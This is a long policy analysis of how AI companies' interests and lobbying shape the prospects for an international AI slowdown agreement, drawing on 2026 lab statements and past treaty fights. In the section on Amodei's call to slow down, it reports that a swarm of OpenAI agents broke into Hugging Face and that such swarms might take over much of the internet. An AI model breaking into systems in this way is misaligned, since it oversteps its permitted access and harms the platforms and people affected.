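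A different rule could reverse the two firms' positions. Expensive testing requirements, for example, might be a small cost for a leader but a serious obstacle for a follower, so the form of an agreement can matter as much as its strictness. In Grossman and Helpman's model, an industry's political power grows with its output. The same may be true of individual firms, so leaders probably have the advantage in lobbying.

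### Side payments at home

A government can also change the firms' calculation by compensating them. At θ = 2 and x = 3, the home government was 3 short of signing. The foreign government could close that gap by paying the home public 3 or the firms only 1.5, because the home government counts the firms' gains double. This is the logic behind Putnam's advice to judge a side payment by its effect on ratification.

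The money can also come from inside the country. Mayer studies such internal side payments, in which domestic groups that gain from a deal compensate those that lose. In one of his examples, from the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, a European Community official visited French prune growers and arranged for them to receive benefits equal to what they would lose from concessions to the Americans. The Community also changed its internal payments to protect tobacco and rice producers.

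If the public fully compensated firms in the worked example, the government could sign any agreement up to 6, whatever the value of θ. Firms would lose nothing, and the public would still gain as long as 10x − x² exceeded 4x. Mayer notes that a divided country whose groups can trade freely with one another resembles a single actor, though not perfectly, because bargaining at home can still change how people behave.

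Side payments may not work well, for two reasons. First, they are often wasteful. At θ = 2, a payment that costs the public two dollars for every dollar firms receive does not make the government more willing to sign. Second, they must depend on the agreement, because a government that could give firms the same money without a deal would have no extra reason to sign one. Grossman and Helpman avoid the second problem by assuming that governments can redistribute income between groups only through trade policy.

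Mayer observes that, under some assumptions, the two governments' use of side payments resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would prefer the other to buy off its own opponents and make the concessions, so neither might do so even though both would gain if both did.

A side payment can also undo part of what the agreement achieves. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, model a president who wants the Senate to ratify an arms treaty. Most senators can't judge whether the adversary will comply, and they distrust a dovish president who might favor cuts even if the adversary cheated. The president can win them over by using a side payment to get the support of a senator who specializes in defense. If this senator is hawkish enough, the endorsement convinces even colleagues who know about the side payment.

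Barack Obama secured ratification of the New START treaty with Russia by agreeing to a major modernization of the American nuclear arsenal. Kreps and colleagues conclude that when dovish presidents cut the arms a treaty covers, increases elsewhere partly offset the cuts. An AI agreement could have the same problem. If a government won the labs' consent with cheap electricity or faster permits for data centers, those concessions might speed up the development it had promised to slow.

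Instead of offering compensation, governments sometimes try to win support for an economic agreement by presenting it as a matter of national security. *Side-payments versus security cards* (1993) suggests that the choice depends on how much domestic resistance compensation meets and how serious the external threat is.

### When lobbying enlarges an agreement

In the cases discussed so far, firms that lose from an agreement make it harder to sign. *Domestic politics and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Marchiori, Dietz and Tavoni, 2017) models an exception in climate policy, where a powerful business lobby can make governments more willing to join an agreement even though the lobby wants higher emissions.

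The model has n identical countries. Each benefits from its own emissions and suffers from everyone's. In each country, a business lobby represents a share β of the benefits, and an environmental lobby represents a share δ of the damage. The government puts weight γ on contributions and 1 − γ on national welfare. Governments first decide whether to join the agreement. The lobbies then offer contributions that depend on how much their country emits, to be paid after emissions are chosen. Members choose the emissions that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

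A country that joins will emit less, so a business lobby that didn't lobby would do worse than if the country had stayed out. The lobby is therefore willing to pay more for a softer limit. The government foresees these larger contributions when it decides whether to join, and they give it another reason to do so. The environmental lobby usually has the opposite effect. It benefits from membership even if it does not lobby, so it pays less once its government has joined.

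In the model, lobbying can greatly increase the size of a stable agreement, which is one that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Without lobbying, the model's formulas give a stable agreement of three countries. With γ and δ both at 0.5, they give four countries when β = 0.3 and 11 when β = 0.5, and every country joins once β reaches about 0.62.

More members do not guarantee lower emissions, because a strong business lobby also raises what each country emits. Marchiori and colleagues find that total emissions fall only if the number of countries is small enough. When lobbying has only a slight influence and business is the stronger side, the limit is 14. Above that, the extra emissions from countries outside the agreement outweigh the benefit of its larger membership.

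The result is less encouraging for talks between two countries. If three identical countries would join without lobbying, two would as well, and a stronger business lobby could then only loosen their limits. The mechanism might matter more for a later agreement among many countries that have AI developers or large data centers.

The effect of lobbying also depends on timing. In a second version of the model, the lobbies make their offers before governments decide whether to join, and the offers depend on that decision. A stronger business lobby then never enlarges the agreement and may shrink it, while a stronger environmental lobby has the opposite effect. So a government may do better to join an AI agreement first and negotiate the details with labs afterward. But labs would probably lobby at both stages, a case Marchiori and colleagues leave to future research.

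### When voters or the leader outweigh firms

In the worked example, the public can prevail even when the government favors firms. At x = 3, the government signs as long as θ is no higher than 1.75, so it can give firms more weight than the public, dollar for dollar, and still sign. This is one reply to the objection that the analysis exaggerates firms' power, given that politicians need votes and that a frightened public or a determined president might impose limits whatever the labs wanted.

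A stronger version of the objection is that the government cares less about a dollar lost by firms than about a dollar gained by the public, so θ is below 1. The government could sign agreements up to 8 at θ = 0.5, and up to 10 at θ = 0, where it ignores firms completely. Even at θ = 1, where it weighs the two equally, firms' losses lower the limit from 10 to 6.

In Grossman and Helpman's model, θ cannot fall below 1 when firms are the only organized group, because their contributions only add to the weight they already have as part of the country. The climate model also includes an environmental lobby, so θ can fall below 1. In that model, the weight of business relative to the victims of pollution is (1 − γ + γβ)/(1 − γ + γδ), which is less than 1 whenever the environmental lobby (δ) is better organized than business (β). With γ = 0.5, β = 0.2 and δ = 0.8, it is about 0.67.

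In the AI example, this weight would allow agreements up to about x = 7.3. The government could then sign one at x = 7, where the public gains 21 and firms lose 28. Mayer argues more generally that an agreement can win enough support at home without benefiting the nation as a whole.

A leader's own views can have an effect similar to a lower θ. Suppose θ is 2 and the president personally values each unit of strictness as much as a public gain of 2. The limit then rises from 2 to 4, as if θ had fallen to 1.5. To offset the firms' extra weight completely, the president would have to value each unit at 4. Strong views can also be a disadvantage, since in the model of arms treaties the presidents most eager for cuts must give up the most to win ratification.

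Public opinion has little force when few people are following the issue. Kreps and colleagues cite a poll from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, in which a majority of Americans supported the treaty but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. More public attention can also make agreement harder. Putnam notes that political controversy often draws in people who worry less about the consequences of having no agreement, and that this seems to have reduced the negotiators' flexibility over the Panama Canal.

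The objection is most convincing after a frightening incident, when θ might drop sharply. But an agreement has to last after the public loses interest. If a government signed at x = 5 when θ was 1, and θ later rose to 1.5, the agreement would exceed the government's new limit of 4. Labs could then press for exemptions or stop cooperating with inspectors, and a leader who still wanted to comply might lack the support to do so.

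## What AI firms have asked governments to do

To gauge which agreements its AI companies would support, a government can look at what they publish, lobby for and do voluntarily. In 2026 the heads of the leading American labs published detailed proposals for regulation, and several asked for help in slowing the technology down. They were much clearer about domestic rules than about the terms they would accept in an agreement with China.

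### Three models for a regulator

By mid-July the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each proposed a way to regulate the most capable AI systems. Each modeled his proposal on an existing body, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic chose the Federal Aviation Administration because he wants a federal agency that can block a model's release immediately. His proposal, published on June 10, went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one independent evaluator.

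Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favors a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the securities industry pays for and the federal government oversees. Reviews of new models would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling them. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a US-led counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. This forum would certify countries and companies, and those that complied would get access to advanced models and markets.

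Only Altman proposes an international institution from the start. The other two proposals would work mainly at Level II, but they could still help an agreement, because a president who can legally stop a release can keep a promise to Beijing even if a lab withdraws its consent. All three executives want the United States to set the terms, which probably makes Washington more likely to accept their ideas and China less likely to.

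The labs also had a practical reason to want formal rules. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes two months in which the Trump administration restricted new models with few published criteria. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. Since these companies faced restrictions even without formal rules, a firm that would rather have no rules might still prefer predictable ones to sudden interventions.

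In early June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that no single lab or company should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A few days later, OpenAI called for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown if necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

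### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They gave two reasons: that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people can understand or control, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

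akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees accounted for 533, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62. By August 4 the total was above 1,300, according to Josh Gottheimer's office's *STATEMENT* (2026), in which the New Jersey congressman backed the letter and called for mandatory rules.

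OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes both endorsements and lists senior signatories from Google DeepMind and Meta, but mentions no endorsement from either company. xAI was notably absent. thezvi also quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Employees who had not signed did not necessarily disagree with the statement.

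The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and they did not propose a treaty, a limit on computing power or a test for deciding when a slowdown should begin. The Decoder points out that they disagree among themselves, as their published comments show. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that governments might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

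A win-set is therefore hard to infer from the statement. Someone who wants strict limits now and someone who would accept them only after a disaster could both sign it. thezvi considers the vagueness deliberate and sensible, because a more explicit text would have attracted fewer names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group, objected that the text understates the danger. Both may be right, but a government preparing for talks would need to know which limits the companies would accept, and the statement does not specify them.

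### Amodei's call to slow down

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) was more specific, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

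By pacing, Amodei means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, not stopping training altogether. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Frontier labs give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this step on its own and asked governments to require it of others.
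2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei expects legal obstacles to some forms of coordination, which would make the second step difficult without government help. One OpenAI employee who signed the July statement mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Labs therefore have a reason to ask the US government for help even if they would all be willing to slow down. As in the two-firm model, each lab must expect the others to pace too, which is harder if the law prevents them from agreeing to do so.

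Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reports how two rivals responded. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised outside oversight similar to Anthropic's. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Neither proposed a limit on the speed of development or conditions for an agreement with China. Hassabis had already given conditional support to a slower pace in January. His July proposal for a standards body is more detailed than either reply, but it covers the testing of models, not the speed of development.

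In November, Anthropic's leader, Amodei, proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He also called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, so at least for now he would probably oppose a treaty that halted frontier development.

### Meta, open models and investors

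Some companies think concentrated control of AI is a greater danger than rapid progress. They mainly advocate open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes a letter supporting open weights that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organized on July 24, 2026. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed it. Four days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that giving many people access to "personal superintelligence" would protect them from a future controlled by a few companies and governments.

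An agreement that stopped companies from publishing dangerous models would conflict with this view, because nobody can recall a model after others have downloaded it, but a limit on training speed might not. Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. According to Willison, the company replied that it had never advocated a ban on open models but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a more capable one.

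OpenAI supports both causes. It signed Huang's letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the pacing statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. These positions are consistent as long as the slowdown applies only to the most advanced models. They become harder to reconcile if open models reach the same level, as the Chinese model Kimi K3 did that summer.

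Investors have a more direct reason to oppose limits, since a slowdown could lose them money. Fortune (2026) reports that in August Amodei defended Anthropic's approach to regulation after the investor Gavin Baker commented on it on the "All-In" podcast. It also reports that David Sacks, a co-host, complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Axios estimates that about 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to AI, so a slowdown could also hurt many people who have never invested directly in a lab.

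Investors and lab staff could oppose each other even if they agreed about the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent. A 10 percent chance over a decade equals a constant hazard of about 1 percent a year. In the two-firm example, pacing could not be an equilibrium until the hazard reached 4 percent a year, or about 33 percent over a decade. That example used invented inputs, but it illustrates how a danger that horrifies an employee may be too small to make a slowdown profitable.

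### A lead over China and an agreement with it

Anthropic's aims toward China show how a single firm can both help and hinder an agreement. Its *2028* (2026), published in May, urges Washington to tighten controls on chip exports, disrupt distillation by Chinese labs and speed up the adoption of AI in democracies. It argues that these measures might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also supports discussions with Chinese experts on AI safety.

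Anthropic argues that the lead would help the discussions. If American and Chinese labs were level, companies would feel more pressure to release models without adequate precautions, and governments might hesitate to regulate them. A large lead would give the United States time to be careful and more influence over safety elsewhere. This is plausible, but a lead does not guarantee restraint, since the leader in the two-firm model raced.

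An agreement to slow down is compatible with Anthropic's aim of keeping the lead, but perhaps not with Beijing's interests. Suppose American labs are 12 months ahead when both sides develop at full speed. If only the Americans halve their speed, the lead disappears in two years. If both sides halve their speed, the gap in capability stays the same, and Chinese labs need 24 months instead of 12 to reach the level American labs have today. A common speed limit would therefore protect Anthropic's lead, while China would be agreeing to stay behind for longer.

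Beijing might ask for something in return, and advanced chips would be an obvious side payment. Amodei rules this out in his November essay, which supports coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic's position is coherent, but it may widen the American win-set by supporting limits on speed while removing one of the concessions that American negotiators could offer to bring China to sign.

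### Statements compared with lobbying

Companies can support regulation in general while opposing the bills that would impose it. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accuses technology companies of paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite of what the companies suggest in public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he cites OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require third-party audits.

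OpenAI could oppose these bills and still sincerely want a national rule. Altman, like Amodei and Hassabis, wants to avoid a patchwork of state laws. But if a state bill fails and Congress passes nothing, the company faces no audit requirement. How OpenAI's lobbyists would respond to the same audits in a federal bill would be better evidence of what the company wants.

A firm's positions on specific bills are also better evidence of what it wants than its political spending. Its federal lobbying can cover chips, taxes and copyright as well as safety, and a political committee supports candidates with views on many other subjects. Even if a firm spends a large sum, we can't tell from the amount whether it would accept an international limit on the speed of AI development.

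Voluntary actions are somewhat more informative than statements because they can require a company to give something up. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in. But a company can reverse a voluntary measure when competition intensifies, and one that accepts inspectors of its own choosing might refuse those of a foreign government. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, left in September, accusing both companies of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

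The White House accord of September 29 might be a better test. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the six signatories promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. These commitments are voluntary, and Basu sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering giving the commitments legal force. Lobbying for this change would be much stronger evidence of a company's intentions than signing was, because the company would be giving up its freedom to withdraw.

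### Would the rules protect incumbents?

Critics suspect that the leading labs want regulation because it would keep competitors out. The labs already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process, while a startup would have to acquire them. A $10 million audit, for instance, would take 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20 percent for one that earns $50 million.

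Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. This objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because an executive can believe that slower progress is safer and also benefit from rules that preserve their firm's lead.

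The main reply is that pacing would hurt the leaders. In a post that The Code archived, a defender of Anthropic's approach argues that its preferred version of "Pacing the Frontier" would limit only the very best models and leave everyone else, including developers of open models, free to catch up. The defender also argues that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because the most capable systems need so much computing power.

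This is a good reply to the charge for speed limits. In the earlier worked example, a cap on the most advanced models also cost the leader money and helped the follower. The reply is less convincing for the other measures Anthropic wants. Mandatory testing would still burden small firms unless the rules exempted less capable models. There may be good security reasons to restrict distillation, but doing so also protects the leader's investment by directly preventing followers from catching up cheaply.

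Amodei also writes that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that pacing would help challengers at the labs' expense. Both can be true only if the labs keep their positions relative to one another while smaller firms gain on all of them. How much smaller firms would gain depends on where governments set the threshold, how long the limit lasts and whether followers may copy the leaders' methods. The charge of self-interest is therefore a reason to examine each rule separately, not to reject any slowdown outright.

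### Could companies' influence make later limits impossible?

Even if the labs now support some restraint, a government that waits may find them harder to restrain. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to limit AI development before they decide to do so. Barnett, who works at MIRI, has in mind an agreement that bans training runs above a certain amount of computing power and moves all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers.

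Barnett identifies 15 developments that could make such an agreement harder or impossible, and company influence is one of them. Company influence aggravates two of the others, society's dependence on AI and states' refusal of international inspections, and growing dependence in turn worsens the effects of company influence. In the terms of the earlier example, θ would rise over time and the government's win-set would shrink.

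But Barnett classes company influence as reversible, unlike most of the developments on his list. An election or a serious accident could reduce it. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and he cites estimates that it cuts the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, if companies delayed an agreement by two years, the computing power needed to train a dangerous model would fall by a factor of between 9 and 3,600. The effects of the delay could therefore be permanent even if the companies later lost their influence.

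The argument's weakness is its assumption that influential companies will oppose restraint. Firms that expect to gain from a slowdown would use their influence to support it, and in 2026 several leading labs asked for the means to bring one about. But a company that is ahead and controlled by its founders may see limits differently after it sells shares to the public or falls behind a rival. Because the labs' support may not last, there is reason to turn it into law quickly.

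### Which agreements each firm might accept

The table below is inferred from what the companies and their leaders have written and signed, because no company has published a list of the international agreements it would accept. The second column covers shared safety tests and incident reports, the third covers a verified speed limit for frontier labs in both the United States and China, and the fourth covers a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models.

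| Company | Shared tests and reports | Verified speed limit | Ban on dangerous open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Likely | Likely, if chip controls remain | Likely, if narrow |
| OpenAI | Likely | Likely, if governments set the pace | Uncertain |
| Google DeepMind | Likely | Possible | Uncertain |
| xAI | Possible | Uncertain, despite Musk's support | Uncertain |
| Meta | Possible | Uncertain | Unlikely |
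| Nvidia | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The judgments about Anthropic and OpenAI are the best supported, since both companies endorsed the July statement and have written at length about slowing down. The entry for Nvidia's view of a speed limit is based mainly on its business. Slower development could reduce demand for its chips, and it also has sales to China to consider. Meta's position is less clear. Its chief scientist signed the pacing statement and Zuckerberg accepted several layers of auditing in the White House accord, but his case for spreading access to powerful AI would be hard to reconcile with limits on open models.

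Firms would probably resist an agreement on tests and incident reports the least, but it would also do the least to slow the race. A speed limit would divide the firms, and its prospects would depend on whether American labs believed that Chinese labs were complying. Adding a ban on dangerous open models to the same agreement might satisfy Anthropic's concerns about misuse but give Meta and Nvidia a stronger reason to fight all of it.

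## How firms blocked or carried earlier treaties

The labs' statements and lobbying give only a rough idea of which AI agreements they would accept. Other industries have had to support or oppose finished treaty texts, and their actions are a better guide to how much influence firms have. In the United States, firms' influence depends partly on an agreement's legal form, because each form gives different people the power to block it.

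### Four routes to an American commitment

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 can defeat it if all 100 vote. The chair of the Foreign Relations Committee can also delay a treaty for years by not scheduling hearings.

Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses. Trade agreements usually take this route, and in 1972 Congress used it for a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers. The process gives the House a vote and makes it harder for a small group of senators to block an agreement. Even when Senate rules require 60 votes to end debate on a bill, opponents need 41 senators to block it, rather than the 34 who can block a treaty.

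An executive agreement binds the country on the president's authority alone. It must rest on the president's constitutional powers or on an existing law, so it gives the government no new power over private companies. A political commitment, such as the Iran nuclear deal of 2015 or the US-China arrangements of 2026, creates no legal obligation.

| Route | Who can block it | How a later president can end it |
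|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 34 senators, or a committee chair who delays it | By giving notice under its withdrawal clause |
| Agreement approved by both houses | Half of either house, or usually 41 senators | By giving notice, but Congress would have to repeal any law that carries it out |
| Executive agreement | Congress, but only by withholding money or changing the law | By a presidential decision |
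| Political commitment | Nobody in Congress directly, but firms can decline to take part | By an announcement at any time |

A treaty is much harder to make than other international agreements but not much harder to leave. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Donald Trump from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, both without a Senate vote. When members of Congress challenged Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defense treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without settling who has the power to end a treaty.

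The domestic law that carries out a treaty may last longer than the treaty commitment, because a president cannot repeal a law alone. If Beijing worried about the next American election, a US statute limiting AI training might reassure it more than the Senate's consent to a treaty would.

### Implementation as a second veto

Most treaty limits on an industry need a domestic law to implement them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Congress passed a statute in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

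Opponents who lose the vote on a treaty can try again when legislators write the law to carry it out. The Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty in April 1997, but the law covering private plants took another 18 months, and inspectors did not reach American commercial plants until 2000. In the meantime, *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warned that Congress was trying to weaken the treaty's verification provisions. Lawmakers did allow the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and they barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

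Firms also have a veto at this stage, because inspectors need their sites, data and staff. A chemical company that refuses a routine inspection can make the government obtain a warrant. An AI lab could do the same, sue, or offer access so narrow that inspectors learn little. The government could respond with tools such as export controls, which it used in 2026 to make Anthropic suspend two models. But it would still need people who can tell whether a training run is what the lab says it is, and many of them work for the labs.

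### Chemical makers and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, stockpiling and use of poison gas. Its inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because some ingredients of medicines and pesticides can be turned into weapons. The American chemical industry worried mainly that these visits would expose trade secrets.

The chemical industry responded by helping to write the rules. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had 193 member companies with more than 90 percent of the country's capacity for basic chemicals, according to FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*. Its president, Frederick Webber, testified nine days before the Senate vote, in a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). He said the association had worked on the treaty for about 20 years and had repeatedly tested the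 inspection and record-keeping rules in practice. Its "top priority" had been to protect confidential business information, and he thought the treaty did so.

The resulting burden was light. Webber estimated that only about 200 facilities would have to file reports and accept inspections. Senator Joseph Biden, who supported the treaty, said that some 1,800 other companies would only have to fill in a short form. Refineries, plastics makers and breweries were exempt. For chemicals with wide commercial uses, the rules applied only to facilities that handled more than 30 tons.

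Staying out of the treaty, on the other hand, would have been costly. It restricts trade with non-members, so America's allies would have had to impose controls on trade with a US chemical industry that exported more than $60 billion a year. The United States had already stopped making chemical weapons and had strict export controls, and Webber said the treaty "simply forces other nations to do what we are already doing".

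Smaller firms were less enthusiastic. Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, argued that the association spoke for 191 companies while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, who thought regulation keeps smaller competitors out because large firms cope with it so well. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical feared that a visitor could copy his company's process by seeing the production line's layout and operating temperatures. A Commerce Department official replied that Dixie would face no inspections for at least three years and could then agree with the department on what to keep off limits.

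Even a single firm could appear on both sides. A board member from Sterling Chemicals signed the association's letter supporting the treaty, while a witness critical of the treaty submitted a letter from another Sterling executive.

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26, a margin that the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, called only "seemingly comfortable". Seven months earlier, despite industry support for the treaty, the Clinton administration had asked the Senate to postpone a vote it expected to lose.

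Several things had changed by April. The treaty was about to take effect without the United States. Bob Dole, who had opposed it as the Republican presidential candidate, endorsed it the day before the vote. Clinton had also agreed to fold the government's arms control agency into the State Department, as Helms had long wanted. That concession looks like a side payment to Helms, the senator best placed to block the treaty.

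The industry had motives besides profit. Chemical makers had lobbied against a ban on chemical warfare in earlier decades, and they changed sides partly to repair a public image damaged by Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. The case is good evidence that an industry can accept foreign inspectors, but weaker evidence that its support decides the outcome.

### Drug makers and the bioweapons protocol

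The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. According to NTI, a nonproliferation organization, Washington could not demand inspections of biological plants in Russia or Iran without accepting the same inspections at home.

The drug industry accepted much of the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) compares the views of the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) with those of a group of scientists who favored strict verification. Both supported annual declarations of facilities that could make weapons, and investigations of suspected violations. They disagreed about visits to plants that had not been accused of violations. The scientists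 considered these visits essential, but PhRMA did not think they were worth the risk to company secrets and reputations.

A drug company could lose a great deal in one visit. According to a 1999 congressional bill, a single bacterial strain can represent a large share of a company's investment. The two groups therefore wanted site managers, not government officials, to decide what visitors could see. They also wanted companies to help vet the inspectors and approve any declaration about their own plants. Drug makers also remembered a 1994 Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana, which the State Department had arranged and handled poorly.

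A 1997 speech in the Congressional Record lists PhRMA among the groups that had repeatedly asked the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the trade group was not hostile to arms control in general.

The protocol never reached the Senate. On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support it. According to USINFO's *Transcript* (2001) of his press conference that day, he denied that lobbying by drug makers had caused the decision and attributed it to an assessment by all the relevant agencies. But one of his objections was that the protocol would endanger "confidential business information". He also objected less to investigations of suspicious sites, which the industry had accepted, although he doubted they would work under this draft.

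The government had its own reasons to object. The Defense Department and the CIA were running secret biodefense research that inspections might expose. Officials also doubted that inspectors would catch cheaters. A cheater can grow a weapon from a tiny sample in equipment with ordinary uses, so the chemical treaty's tonnage thresholds are little help. Dando and Whitby (2025) report that Mahley later said the United States was also concerned that many people saw the chemical treaty as a model for the protocol.

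Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, report that the United States was the only country at the talks not to support the text, and that a U.S. review had found 37 problems with it. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, said his administration would have "embraced" the protocol. If Harris is right, drug makers' objections mattered only because the new administration's officials were already skeptical.

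The industry probably had more influence on the text than on the final decision. Its demands to control access helped weaken the inspections, and weak inspections gave officials a reason to reject the protocol as ineffective. An industry can therefore help defeat an agreement by negotiating protections for itself, even if it does not oppose the agreement outright.

### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

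DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. After scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, the company spent about a decade arguing that the evidence did not justify strict limits.

DuPont changed its position on CFCs in two steps. In 1986 the company and the industry's main lobby group came out in favor of an international limit on the growth of CFC production. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 went further, requiring industrial countries to halve their use by the end of the century. In March 1988, DuPont told senators that it saw no need to stop making CFCs. The Senate approved the protocol on March 14 by 83 votes to 0, and ten days later DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

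The prospect of substitutes helps to explain the first step. None was ready for most uses in 1986, but DuPont thought it could bring some to market in about five years if regulation made them worth buying. CFCs also provided only about 2 percent of its revenue. The second step came after a scientific panel reported, the day after the Senate vote, that ozone was already declining over much of the Northern Hemisphere.

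Having no treaty had also become less attractive to DuPont. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and by 1986 environmental groups were pressing for further rules in court. Without a treaty, DuPont could expect American limits that did not apply to its European and Japanese competitors. International limits would bind those competitors too and create demand for substitutes that DuPont was well placed to sell.

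Other countries had separate reasons to join. The protocol banned imports of CFCs from non-members, and in 1990 its members created a fund to help developing countries pay for the transition. China and India joined in the next two years. DuPont's change of position made the treaty easier to negotiate and carry out, but it can't explain the unanimous Senate vote on its own. When the Senate voted, a Republican president, environmental groups and most of the affected industry supported the treaty.

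### The weapons laboratories and the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. In the United States, it mainly affected Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the laboratories that design nuclear weapons and vouch for their reliability. Unlike ordinary firms, they belonged to the government and were run by contractors such as the University of California and Lockheed Martin.

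The test ban would take away the laboratories' most direct way of checking a nuclear weapon. To win their acceptance, the Clinton administration offered a side payment in the form of a program of simulations and smaller experiments that cost about $4.5 billion a year. The president also gave them an escape clause by promising to consider leaving the treaty if officials could no longer certify an important type of weapon without testing.

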